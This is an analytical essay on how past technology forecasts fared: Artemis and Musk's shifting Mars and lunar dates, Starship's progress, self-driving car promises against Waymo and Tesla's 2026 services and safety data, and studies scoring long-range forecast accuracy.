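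In 2009 a review committee led by the aerospace executive Norman Augustine reported that, on its expected budget, NASA could not pay for a lunar lander until well into the 2030s, "if ever". In 2010 President Barack Obama proposed cancelling the programme. He said of the Moon that "we've been there before", and set targets of sending astronauts to an asteroid by 2025 and into orbit around Mars by the mid-2030s, with a landing later. NASA then replaced the trip to an asteroid with a plan to have a robot bring a piece of an asteroid close to the Moon, where astronauts could visit it. This substitution didn't save the mission, which the next administration ended in 2017.

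Budgets were the deciding factor in all three cancellations, in 1970, the early 1990s and 2010. The dates also became easier to ignore. Kennedy set his less than nine years ahead, but the Mars date set in 1990 was 29 years away and the one set in 2010 about 25, so the officials who chose those Mars dates would be long out of office when they came due.

### Artemis

The current American programme, Artemis, began in December 2017, when President Donald Trump directed NASA to return to the Moon and then go to Mars. NASA planned a Moon landing in 2028. In March 2019 Vice President Mike Pence told it to land by 2024 instead, and said the country was in a space race again, this time mainly with China.

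In 2021, NASA hired SpaceX, the rocket company that Elon Musk founded in 2002, to build a Moon lander based on its very large Starship rocket. The target was a 2024 landing, which many people considered unrealistic even then, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Shares Early Planning for Artemis III* (2026). NASA moved the landing to 2025, then 2026, then 2027.

In February 2026 Jared Isaacman, the NASA administrator, moved the Moon landing again, from Artemis III to Artemis IV, which is planned for 2028. On Artemis III, a crew will instead practise docking with the landers in Earth orbit. Isaacman argued that the old plan went straight from one flight around the Moon to a landing, whereas Apollo had built up to its landing through many missions (Wattles, 2026, *NASA abruptly adds a new step to its path to moon landing*). *What's next for NASA?* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) gives two further reasons.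 SpaceX needed more refuelling tests than it had planned, and a crew that finds a fault in Earth orbit can get home in hours rather than the days it would take from the Moon.

These are good reasons, and NASA announced the change openly. But if "Artemis III" succeeds in 2027, it will not be the Moon landing that the name referred to until February 2026. The landing is now planned for 2028, the same date NASA had before Pence's speech. NASA set earlier dates over the seven years in between and met none of them, though its original estimate may still prove right.

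Artemis II took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, the first people to go there since 1972. *When will SpaceX and Blue Origin fly to the moon?* (Dinner, 2026) describes the closely spaced schedule that a NASA manager set out in October for the remaining steps. Artemis III is due to fly in the third quarter of 2027. SpaceX is due to land a Starship on the Moon without a crew before the end of that year, and Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, is due to land its own craft early in 2028. NASA would then choose one of them for the crewed landing. In one place Dinner gives early 2028 as the target for that landing, but other reports give late 2028, which would leave more time for Blue Origin's test.

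SpaceX and Blue Origin are both already behind schedule. In late 2025 Politico obtained an internal SpaceX schedule that put the first refuelling between two Starships in June 2026, an uncrewed landing in June 2027 and the crewed landing in September 2028, according to *SpaceX Starship timeline delays astronaut moon landing for NASA's Artemis 3 mission*. The refuelling date has passed without a test, and the uncrewed landing has moved to the last months of 2027. The crewed landing date hasn't moved, so all the delay so far has reduced the time for testing. Blue Origin lost its launch site in May 2026 when a New Glenn rocket exploded on the ground, so it has postponed the first flight of its smaller cargo lander, according to CNN's *‘The most complicated launch campaign ever’* (2026).

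China plans to land people on the Moon by 2030. NASA wants to do so before China and to build a base for long stays in the 2030s, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*. The 1969 report's date for such a base was about fifty years earlier.

### Elon Musk's dates for Mars

Most of the confident dates for Mars since 2009 have come from Musk. Maciej Ceglowski lists them in *Musk on Mars* (2026). He thinks that nobody can reach Mars before 2050, so his list should be checked against other reports. Most of the entries also appear in other reports, with matching dates. He makes two mistakes. He dates to 2017 an interview in which Musk compared cargo flights to Mars with "a train leaving the station", but Morris had already reported it in *Elon Musk Details Plans for Regular Flights to Mars* (2016). He also reads "20 to 30 years" from 2026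 as 2056 to 2066 instead of 2046 to 2056.

The table also includes a 2022 statement from TRT World's *Mission impossible* (2025) and a July 2026 statement from the Chinese technology site IT Home (2026). Another source is The Independent's *Elon Musk reveals first Mars mission date* (2024).

| Musk's statement | Date for people on Mars | Years ahead | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2020 or 2025 | 11 or 16 | Ceglowski; IT Home (2020 only) |
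| 2011 | 2021 at best, 2026–2031 at worst | 10, or 15–20 | Ceglowski; TRT World (best case) |
| 2012 | 2024–2027 | 12–15 | Ceglowski |
| 2013 | 2025 | 12 | Ceglowski |
| June 2016 | 2025, after a launch in 2024 | 9 | Ceglowski; Morris (launch) |
| September 2016 | 2025 or 2026 | 9–10 | Ceglowski |
| 2017 | 2024 | 7 | Ceglowski |
| December 2020 | 2026, or 2024 with luck | 6 or 4 | Ceglowski; IT Home |
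| December 2021 | 2026 at best, 2031 at worst | 5–10 | Ceglowski |
| 2022 | 2029 | 7 | TRT World |
| September 2024 | 2028 | 4 | Ceglowski; The Independent |
| March 2025 | 2029, more likely 2031 | 4 or 6 | Ceglowski |
| July 2026 | 2031–2033 | 5–7 | IT Home |

Every forecast for 2025 or earlier has failed, and nobody can now reach Mars in 2026. Musk often hedged. In 2016 he said the schedule required SpaceX to "get lucky", and the worst cases he gave in 2011 and 2021 both extend to 2031, which has not yet passed. But in 2020 he was "highly confident" of 2026. His dates used to be a decade or more away, and since 2020 they have mostly been four to seven years away.

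The dates for a first landing on Mars without a crew have moved too. SpaceX announced in 2016 that it would send a modified capsule called Red Dragon in 2018. Early in 2017 it moved the flight to 2020, and that summer Musk dropped the capsule for a much larger rocket, which would land cargo in 2022. By 2024 the date was 2026. In May 2025 Musk planned to land five Starships in the 2026 launch window, 20 in the next, 100 in 2031 and 500 in 2033, though he gave the 2026 flight a "50-50 chance" that same month.

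These dates move in jumps because of the planets' orbits. A ship can reach Mars on a reasonable amount of fuel only when Earth and Mars line up in the right way. Earth takes 365 days to go around the Sun and Mars takes 687, so the alignment repeats after

1 / (1/365 − 1/687) ≈ 780 days,

or about 26 months. The window lasts a few weeks, and a company that misses it by a month loses over two years. SpaceX has missed the 2026 window, and the next opens in late 2028.

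Musk's forecast for a city on Mars moved earlier even as his date for the first landing slipped. In 2016 he estimated that Mars would have a million people 20 to 50 launch windows after the first landing, or 43 to 108 years. In 2024 he aimed for a self-sustaining city in about 20 years, which covers only nine windows. If such a city needs a million people, SpaceX would have to send about 110,000 in each window, or 1,100 ships carrying 100 people each. Under Musk's 2025 plan, SpaceX would still be sending fewer than half that many ships per window by 2033.

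### From Mars to the Moon

In January 2025 someone suggested to Musk that the Moon could supply fuel for his Mars missions. "No, we're going straight to Mars," he replied. "The Moon is a distraction." Thirteen months later he announced that SpaceX had "already shifted focus to building a self-growing city on the Moon". He thought this might take less than ten years, while a city on Mars would take more than twenty.

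This is substitution, since a city on the Moon has replaced landings on Mars as the next milestone. Musk denies that he has given up Mars. He wrote that SpaceX would start on a city on Mars in five to seven years, and that the change would delay it by no more than five years. His reason for going to the Moon first is that ships can leave every ten days and arrive in two, while ships to Mars can leave only every 26 months and take six months to arrive. More frequent flights let engineers learn much faster.

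The argument is sound, but it was just as sound in 2016 and in January 2025, so it can't by itself explain why Musk changed his mind when he did. Other things had changed. SpaceX bought Musk's AI company, xAI, that same February and sold shares to the public in June, and NASA had been pressing it to deliver the lander. In *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* (2026), Matija Renčelj of the European Space Policy Institute describes the interest in the Moon as a response to Washington's priorities and to investors. Joseph Gonzalez, an aerospace professor who worked on Artemis for about a decade, says in the same article that SpaceX still wants Mars and is using the Moon as a proving ground. Both could be right. Ceglowski is more pessimistic, arguing that xAI will absorb whatever money SpaceX earns and that shareholders will never agree to pay for a colony.

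SpaceX's share offering suggests that the company is unsure of its own dates for Mars. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX gave investors no date for a Mars colony because it considers the necessary technology new and unproven, though it aims to send cargo without a crew as early as 2028. The board also granted Musk a billion shares that he receives only if SpaceX reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and a permanent colony on Mars has at least a million inhabitants. The grant has no deadline. In June, traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave SpaceX less than a 20% chance of sending people to Mars by 2030.

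Musk talks about the Moon with fewer reservations. In July 2026 he expected to carry up to "tens of thousands" of people to a lunar base within ten years, though he admitted that this was a rather outrageous figure when only a dozen or so people had ever been to the Moon (Folk, 2026, *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*). SpaceX's prospectus describes factories on the Moon that would make satellites for AI computing, which gives the lunar city a commercial purpose that the Mars city never had. But nobody has built a factory on the Moon, and investors can't yet tell whether one would ever be profitable.

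### What Starship can do so far

All these plans depend on Starship, which consists of a booster and an upper stage, called Ship, that carries crew or cargo. Musk presented its first design in 2016. In 2019 he said it could take people to orbit within a year. It first flew in April 2023 and failed within minutes. It first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, on its fourteenth test flight, without a crew. SpaceX had planned to leave it there for ten hours but brought it down after about two, according to Engadget's *SpaceX’s first attempt to catch both Starship stages takes place November 13* (2026).

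The next flight, on 13 November, was the best yet. Ship released 26 internet satellites and stayed up for 22 and a half hours before two mechanical arms on the launch tower caught it. SpaceX had never tried to catch Ship before. The booster was lost in the Gulf of Mexico, and early reports disagreed about the cause. *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* (Wall, 2026) mentions a low-fuel alarm, while *SpaceX Catches Starship Upper Stage From Orbit on Flight 15* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports a company spokesman's first guess, a guidance fault. Air traffic notices gave 16 December as the earliest date for the sixteenth flight, but it could slip into 2027 (TuttoTech's *Starship Flight 16 potrebbe arrivare il 16 dicembre*, 2026).

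SpaceX still has to show that one Starship can refuel another in orbit. Starship uses nearly all its propellant just to reach orbit, so it can't go further until other ships refill it. The rocket equation gives the amount. If a ship must change its speed by Δ*v* and its exhaust leaves at speed *u*, then

starting mass / final mass = e^(Δ*v* / *u*).

Flying from Earth orbit to the Moon's surface and back up to lunar orbit takes a total change in velocity of about 9 km/s. Starship's exhaust leaves at about 3.7 km/s, so the lander must weigh around 11 times as much at the start as at the end. If it weighs 120 tonnes empty, which is only a guess, it must start with some 1,250 tonnes of propellant, most of what its tanks can hold.

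Universe Today's *NASA Updates Artemis Program, Adding a Mission and Delaying Lunar Landing* estimates that filling one lander will take 10 to 15 tanker flights, with each tanker bringing the 100 to 150 tonnes SpaceX expects. The previous version of Starship managed only about 35 tonnes in tests, and at that rate a full tank would take more than 40 flights. The propellant is extremely cold and boils away during storage. In 2024 SpaceX moved liquid oxygen between two tanks inside one Ship, but by early December 2026 it hadn't moved any between two ships.

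A one-way cargo flight to Mars needs less than half as much propellant, because a ship can use the Martian air to slow down. But a returning crew would have to make propellant on Mars from ice and the carbon dioxide in the air, which nobody has done on the necessary scale.

The forecast for a lunar city depends mostly on the forecast for how often Starship will fly. If each ship carries 100 passengers and needs ten tankers to refuel it, moving 10,000 people would take 1,100 launches, not counting cargo. SpaceX has launched Starship 15 times in three and a half years and has yet to fly the same Ship, the upper stage, twice. Musk wants 10,000 launches a year by 2030, and at that rate the 1,100 launches would take about six weeks.

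Musk's defenders reply, with good reason, that SpaceX usually does what it promises, only late. It first landed a Falcon 9 booster after a launch in December 2015, and by November 2025 it had flown reused boosters 500 times. No other company had a comparable record. It also took NASA astronauts to the space station in 2020. Falcon Heavy, which in June 2016 was expected to make its first test flight within months, flew in February 2018. Musk's record across all his projects is more mixed.

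The reply supports the forecast that Starship will eventually work, and so does the catch in November. The reply is weaker evidence about a city on Mars. Satellite operators and NASA were already paying for launches, so reusable boosters had customers as soon as they worked, and SpaceX could test them on flights those customers had paid for. No customer has yet offered to pay for a town on Mars. SpaceX has also never had to keep people alive for years without supplies from Earth, which takes different skills from building rockets.

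### What a city needs that a landing does not

A crew that lands and returns can bring everything it uses. Even that is hard for Mars, the astronomer Chris Impey told TRT World, because the trip lasts at least two years and needs enormous supplies whether three people go or six. A city has to make most of what it uses, or food imports will fill its ships. An astronaut's food weighs about 1.8 kg a day including packaging, or about 660 kg a year. A million people would need 660,000 tonnes a year, enough to fill 6,600 Starships carrying 100 tonnes each.

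So a city needs life support that turns nearly all its waste back into air, water and food. The space station recovers about 98% of its water, but at best around half the oxygen in the carbon dioxide that its crew breathe out, and nearly all its food comes from Earth. The best-known attempt to recycle all three was Biosphere 2, a sealed complex of greenhouses in Arizona that eight people entered in 1991. Microbes in the rich soil used up oxygen faster than the plants replaced it. After sixteen months, oxygen had fallen from 21% of the air to about 14%, and the managers pumped more in. A crew on Mars might have to wait more than two years for such help.

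Growing food also takes power. If each person needs 40 square metres of crops under lamps that draw 300 watts per square metre for sixteen hours a day, the lamps alone would use an average of roughly 8 kilowatts per person, about six times US electricity use per person. Sunlight could replace some of the lamps, though Mars gets less than half as much of it as Earth, and dust storms can dim it for weeks. On most of the Moon, night lasts two weeks, but some peaks near the south pole get nearly constant sunlight. Elsewhere a city would probably need nuclear reactors.

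NASA's Curiosity rover measured about 0.67 millisieverts of radiation a day on the surface of Mars. Someone living there without shielding would pass NASA's career limit for astronauts, 600 millisieverts, in about two and a half years. A Chinese lander measured about twice that rate on the Moon, which has no air to block it. A few metres of soil would block most of the radiation, so settlers could live underground, but they would need tunnels, and nobody has moved soil on that scale beyond Earth. Nobody knows whether children would grow up healthy in Martian gravity, which is 38% of Earth's, or in lunar gravity, which is 17%.

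Whether people would stay may be the hardest thing to forecast. The Dutch company Mars One announced in 2012 that it would land four settlers on Mars in 2023, on a one-way trip, and claimed more than 200,000 applicants. One of its finalists later put the real number of applications below 3,000. The company postponed the landing several times and went bankrupt in 2019, so no applicant ever had to decide whether to go. Applying, like joining Pan Am's club, took little commitment because no ship was ready to leave.

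Antarctica is a better comparison. It has breathable air, normal gravity and plenty of water, and planes can reach much of it within a day in summer. People have lived there year-round since the 1950s. About 5,000 stay in summer and 1,000 in winter, almost all of them scientists and support staff on temporary contracts. A treaty bans mining, which removes one reason to settle, but few people have ever asked to move there. A Moon base of the kind NASA plans for the 2030s would be much like an Antarctic station, with crews who stay for a few months.

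## What happened to the forecasts of self-driving cars?

Self-driving cars are a more useful case than flying cars or cities on Mars because part of the technology arrived after the forecast dates had passed. In late 2026, people in parts of at least fifteen American cities can pay for a ride in a driverless car. Some forecasters also predicted that people would be able to buy a car that drives itself anywhere, which is not yet possible.

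Engineers distinguish the two with a scale from the standards body SAE International. A Level 2 car steers and brakes, but a person has to watch it constantly. A Level 4 car needs no supervision under certain conditions, such as on the streets of one city. A Level 5 car would drive under all conditions, but none exists, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers.

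### The promises of 2012 to 2019

At Google's headquarters on 25 September 2012, California's governor signed a law on testing self-driving cars. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said there that one could "count on one hand the number of years" before people would be able to experience the technology (Mountain View Voice, 2012), which meant 2017 at the latest. The same day he also forecast, more cautiously, that the cars would be commercially available within a decade.

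Ford announced on 16 August 2016 that it would have a "high-volume, fully autonomous" Level 4 car in commercial service in 2021. Electrek's *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016) reprints the press release and comments that the date was in line with most of the car industry. According to Durbin (2016), in *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*, the car would have no steering wheel or pedals and would serve ride-hailing companies, with sales to consumers later.

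A month later John Zimmer, co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, went further, forecasting that self-driving cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years and that private car ownership would "all-but end" in major US cities by 2025 (*Lyft Co-Founder*). He expected self-driving cars to provide all of Lyft's rides within ten years, by September 2026 (Engadget's *Lyft expects self-driving cars to handle most rides in 5 years* (2016)).

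General Motors told investors in November 2017 that it would launch driverless taxis at scale in dense cities in 2019, through its subsidiary Cruise.

Elon Musk made the most forecasts, on behalf of Tesla. In October 2014 he thought that by 2023 a person would be able to get into a car, go to sleep and wake up at their destination. In December 2015 he expected "complete autonomy in approximately two years". In October 2016 he promised that a Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without anyone touching the controls. At a Tesla investor event in April 2019 he said, "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road". Every year from 2018 to 2025 he expected some form of full autonomy that year or the next.

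| Forecast | Date named | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2012: people can experience the cars | 2017 | Driverless rides opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
| Google, 2012: commercially available | 2022 | Met, in limited areas |
| Musk, 2014: passengers can sleep on the way | 2023 | Tesla taxis without a monitor since January 2026, in limited areas |
| Musk, 2015: complete autonomy | 2017 | Unmet |
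| Ford, 2016: high-volume Level 4 car | 2021 | Abandoned in 2022 |
| Lyft, 2016: most rides in self-driving cars | 2021 | Unmet |
| Lyft, 2016: private car ownership all but ends in major cities | 2025 | Unmet |
| General Motors, 2017: driverless taxis at scale | 2019 | Cruise opened to the public in San Francisco in 2022 and closed in 2024 |
| Musk, 2019: over a million robotaxis | 2020 | About 1,300 |

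Musk's 2014 forecast looked furthest ahead and missed by about three years, much less than his later forecasts did. Ford gave up when its partner Argo AI closed in October 2022, and said that profitable self-driving cars at scale were still a long way off. Lyft had already sold its self-driving division to Toyota in 2021. Lyft provided 828 million rides in 2024, or about 16 million a week, so even if it provided all of Waymo's current rides, only about 3% of its rides would be driverless.

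### What exists in late 2026

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, is far ahead of its American rivals. By early October 2026 it had more than 4,000 driverless vehicles in 15 US markets and was giving over 500,000 paid rides a week (Formosa Deportiva, 2026, *Teslas Cybercab had a rocky first month in Austin*, reposted from CNBC). It began service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa only in September and is admitting riders there gradually (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Late in October it added nearly 250 square miles to its service in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

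*Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses more detailed figures from California's regulator. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in the state in September, about 50% more than a year earlier but only about 8% more than in April. Its cars drove 47.9% of their miles that quarter without a passenger, up from 41.1% the quarter before. Some of those empty miles may be preparation for new areas, but they cost money, and the figures don't show whether the service makes a profit.

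Tesla started its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a monitor in each car, and began removing the monitors in January 2026. Musk had planned to have 500 cars there by the end of 2025. *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后* (刘, 2026) reported that only about 20 Teslas were running without a monitor in June 2026, all of them in Austin. *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) cites an independent tracking site's estimate that the fleet had grown to more than 1,300 vehicles by 2 December. The fleet includes the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla still puts a safety driver in every car.

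Tesla also claimed 10 million autonomous miles that day, but didn't say whether that included supervised driving. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* reported that Tesla had claimed only one million unsupervised miles in early September, so either the fleet's mileage has grown very fast or the new total includes miles driven with a monitor. Even so, Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million miles.

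Other companies run driverless taxis. Amazon's Zoox began charging for rides in Las Vegas in August 2026, and the Chinese company Baidu reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week in autumn 2025.

### How safe are they?

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver up to June 2026. They were in about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, and Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. According to Waymo, its cars had 95% fewer of these crashes and 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury.

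The human figures come from police reports in the counties where Waymo operates, and Waymo's analysts give more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. They count crashes regardless of fault. They also raise the human rate for injury crashes, because about a third of them are never reported to the police. They don't adjust the rate for serious crashes, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

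Other limits of the comparison with human drivers favour Waymo. The human average includes drunk and tired drivers, so the comparison doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive person in a new car. The human figures leave out freeways, where Waymo now also drives, and the cities in the data get hardly any snow. Waymo's own staff did the analysis, although a peer-reviewed journal published an earlier version covering 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

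The independent IIHS study of July 2026 found a smaller but still large difference. It started with 736 crashes that companies had reported to the federal regulator between 2021 and 2024, and kept only the 22% that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. Waymo's own page claims 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Both results may be right, because IIHS also counted crashes without injuries and studied an earlier period, but the gap is a reason not to rely on either number alone.

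IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, since no other company publishes its driverless miles. 刘 reports that regulators knew of 17 crashes in Tesla's Austin fleet between July 2025 and April 2026, all with a monitor in the car. This is too little data to compare Tesla's driverless service with Waymo's or with human drivers.

### From a good demonstration to a reliable car

Google's cars already drove well in 2012. That August the company said they had covered more than 300,000 miles under computer control without an accident, with people on board ready to take over. It was an impressive demonstration, but 300,000 miles is too few to show that a car is safe. If crashes happen independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, a company has to keep driving without a crash until that chance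 falls to 5%, which happens at about

*n* = 3/*r* miles.

Waymo's benchmarks give the human rates for injury crashes in its cities, and the rate for deaths is the national one.

| Event | Human drivers have one about every | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with an injury | 265,000 miles | 800,000 |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 4.8 million miles | 14 million |
| Death | 80 million miles | 240 million |

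Google's 300,000 miles couldn't rule out a rate of ten injury crashes per million miles, nearly three times the human rate. Musk's coast-to-coast drive would have been even weaker evidence, because it covers only about 2,800 miles. Tesla would have needed to repeat it about 280 times without an injury crash to show that its car matched the human rate.

More miles are needed if the car is only slightly safer than human drivers. If its true death rate is 20% lower, the difference can be distinguished from chance only after about 4.3 billion miles, a distance over which human drivers would have had about 54 deaths. Waymo has needed far fewer miles to show an advantage in serious crashes because the difference is so large. But human drivers at the national rate would have had only three or four deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles, so its record is still too short to establish much about deaths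 alone.

Most of the remaining failures come from rare situations. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of rare event, and a car meets each kind once in 100 million miles on average. The car then meets a rare event about every 10,000 miles, but after 10 million miles of testing the engineers will have seen less than a tenth of the kinds. Even if they fix every problem they have seen, about nine in ten of the next rare events will be new. These numbers are invented, but they show how progress can look fast at first and then slow down for years.

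In 2017 Musk told a TED audience that the hard part was making a self-driving car work more than 99.9% of the time, since nobody would sleep in a car that crashed once in a thousand trips. In the same answer he forecast that people would be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years.

One way Waymo gets around the problem is to have people help the cars remotely. In California they did so 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about once every 200 miles, according to Hubbard. Stopping to wait for advice delays the trip but can prevent a crash. Waymo can therefore open a service before its software can handle every situation, as long as the car detects that it needs help. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so Waymo still needs more staff as its cars drive more miles.

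Waymo also relies on detailed maps and on lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Maps that show the lanes and traffic lights leave the car less to work out, but Waymo has to prepare each area before opening service there. Tesla uses cameras and lighter maps, which should make its cars cheaper and let it expand to new cities faster. Before 2026, this approach had not brought Tesla success any sooner than Waymo, but its recent growth may be a sign that the approach is starting to work.

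One rare accident led to the closure of Cruise, Waymo's main American rival. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, but its software misread the collision, and the car dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over to the kerb. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's permit and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise stopped all its driverless rides, and General Motors ended its funding in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. Waymo kept running, but every date that Google, Ford, General Motors and Lyft had set for launching a service had passed before the accident.

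Regulation explains less of the delay than Musk has suggested. Texas has allowed driverless cars on its roads since 2017, but Tesla didn't offer rides there until 2025.

### How far the milestone narrowed

The companies that forecast Level 4 taxis were right about the kind of service that would come first, but Ford and General Motors were wrong about who would provide it and how soon it could operate at scale. The service Brin forecast began about three years later than he predicted and has taken another six years to reach fifteen markets.

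Even these cities are only partly open. In September Waymo launched in Las Vegas on a section of the Strip and in some nearby neighbourhoods (Asianet Newsable's *Waymo Opens Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*). The range of places where the cars drive can also shrink. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026 and resumed at the end of July. The company was open about its narrower goal. John Krafcik, then its chief executive, said in 2018 that self-driving cars would always have some constraints. A taxi that serves part of Las Vegas is not the "complete autonomy" that Musk forecast in 2015.

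Musk's forecasts about privately owned cars have not yet come true. Tesla's customers can buy software called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", but they must watch the road while it drives. Tesla has invited selected customers to buy a Cybercab for $29,990 plus $299 a month, and aims to deliver the first cars in December 2026, mainly in Austin (Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas*, 2026). An owner would have a private car that drives itself, but it has no steering wheel, so it could go only where Tesla's software can take it.

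## How often do technology forecasts come true?

Flying cars, cities on Mars and self-driving cars are famous partly because people forecast them wrongly, so we can't use them to estimate how often technology forecasts fail. People repeat wrong forecasts because they are funny, and hardly anyone remembers who correctly said that telephones would get cheaper. If a thousand forecasts appear in print and people still quote the twenty funniest a century later, all twenty will be wrong, whether 700 or 950 of the thousand came true.

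Many of the funniest forecasts were predictions that something would never happen. A page of quotations called *Calibrated Forecasts* credits the physicist Lord Kelvin with saying in 1895 that "heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible". Nobody seems to have traced the remark to its source, though Kelvin did write in an 1896 letter that he had not "the smallest molecule of faith" in any aircraft except balloons.

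Other cases are better documented. A New York Times editorial of 9 October 1903 guessed that developing a machine that could really fly might take one to ten million years, and the Wright brothers flew ten weeks later. Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, said in September 1933 that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Physicists started the first nuclear reactor nine years later. Richard Woolley called space travel "utter bilge" when he became Britain's Astronomer Royal in 1956, partly because he thought nobody would ever pay for it. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite the next year.

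These forecasts should be counted along with Ford's and Moller's. Counting only broken promises makes forecasters look too optimistic, and counting only the "nevers" makes them look too timid. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared both kinds of prediction by Americans with what happened. Predictions that things would stay as they were did about as well as predictions of change. Overall, fewer than half had come true or were in the process of coming true, although even the latest had had 36 years.

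Wise also found that general technical expertise helped forecasters only weakly, if at all, and that expertise in the particular field didn't help. This gives some support to Agar and Whatley's view that experts are as prone to horizon bias as anyone, though it doesn't show that experts do worse.

The predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than those about the technology itself. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* gives the example of railways, which both supporters and opponents expected to replace the horse. But people and goods still needed horses to get to the station, so the number of horses in Britain kept growing until 1905.

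### The 1967 list for the year 2000

The most closely studied set of technology forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener. It lists 100 technical innovations that they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight reviewers with scientific and industrial backgrounds to grade each forecast from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). About 45 of the 100 passed, meaning that their average grade was 2 or better.

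The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, pervasive use of computers in business, and satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation for months or years and mining with nuclear explosives.

Kahn and Wiener's list also includes "individual flying platforms". The American company Hiller flew one in 1955, twelve years before the list was published, so the forecast was already true if it meant only that such platforms would exist, but it is still false if it meant that they would be in common use. Another item combines permanent stations in orbit and on the Moon with travel between planets. By 2000, crews had lived on the Soviet, later Russian, station Mir for most of the years since 1986, but nobody had been to the Moon since 1972. A reviewer who gives the whole item one grade has to decide how much credit to give for the station.

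Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, tried to work out how confident Kahn and Wiener had been in their list of 100 innovations. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for the "great likelihood" of each one, and that they would probably agree in 90 to 95% of cases. That wording could mean only that they thought most of the items fairly likely, but they followed the list with 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they called even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have thought each of the first 100 more than 83% likely. If they had been well calibrated, at least 83 or so would have come true, but about 45 did.

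They did write that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser thinks readers will naturally take the list as predictions anyway, which seems right because it is headed "very likely". He is less sure whether 45% is a bad score, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same hundred items, so it's hard to tell which forecasts were bold and which were obvious.

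The score also depends on who grades the forecasts. Andy Hines, who teaches forecasting at the University of Houston, regraded Kahn and Wiener's list and found that 49% of the items had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% had come close.

Graders disagree widely about Ray Kurzweil's predictions. A widely repeated claim is that 86% of them were right, counting 115 of 147 as correct and 12 more that were off by only a year or two. The programmer Dan Luu checked the same list and gave him 7%. Luu is a single strict grader, so 7% may well be too low, but a grading method that produces such different scores can't settle much. Luu's highest score, 100%, went to the economist Bryan Caplan, who mostly bet against other people's bold claims. Betting against dramatic change is evidently safer when the forecaster can choose which claims to bet against.

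### Existing by the date, or arriving near it

Two studies of long-range forecasts seem to contradict each other. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports an average accuracy of 76% for forecasts made in the 1990s about warfare around 2020. It also summarises a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, in which 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer-range forecasts did.

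Kott and Perconti took 81 forecasts from five sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. They removed the forecasters' caveats, so that "X may be possible if research goes well" became "X will be available". Ten senior scientists employed by the US Army then scored each forecast from 0 to 1, with partial credit. A forecast counted as entirely true if, by 2020, anyone in a technologically developed country had built a system and qualified it in tests, offered it for sale, or put it into use, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti chose this rule because armies often wait for a war before they buy a weapon in quantity, so a lack of large orders is weak evidence that a weapon doesn't work.

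Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 would have to come true between 2007 and 2013.

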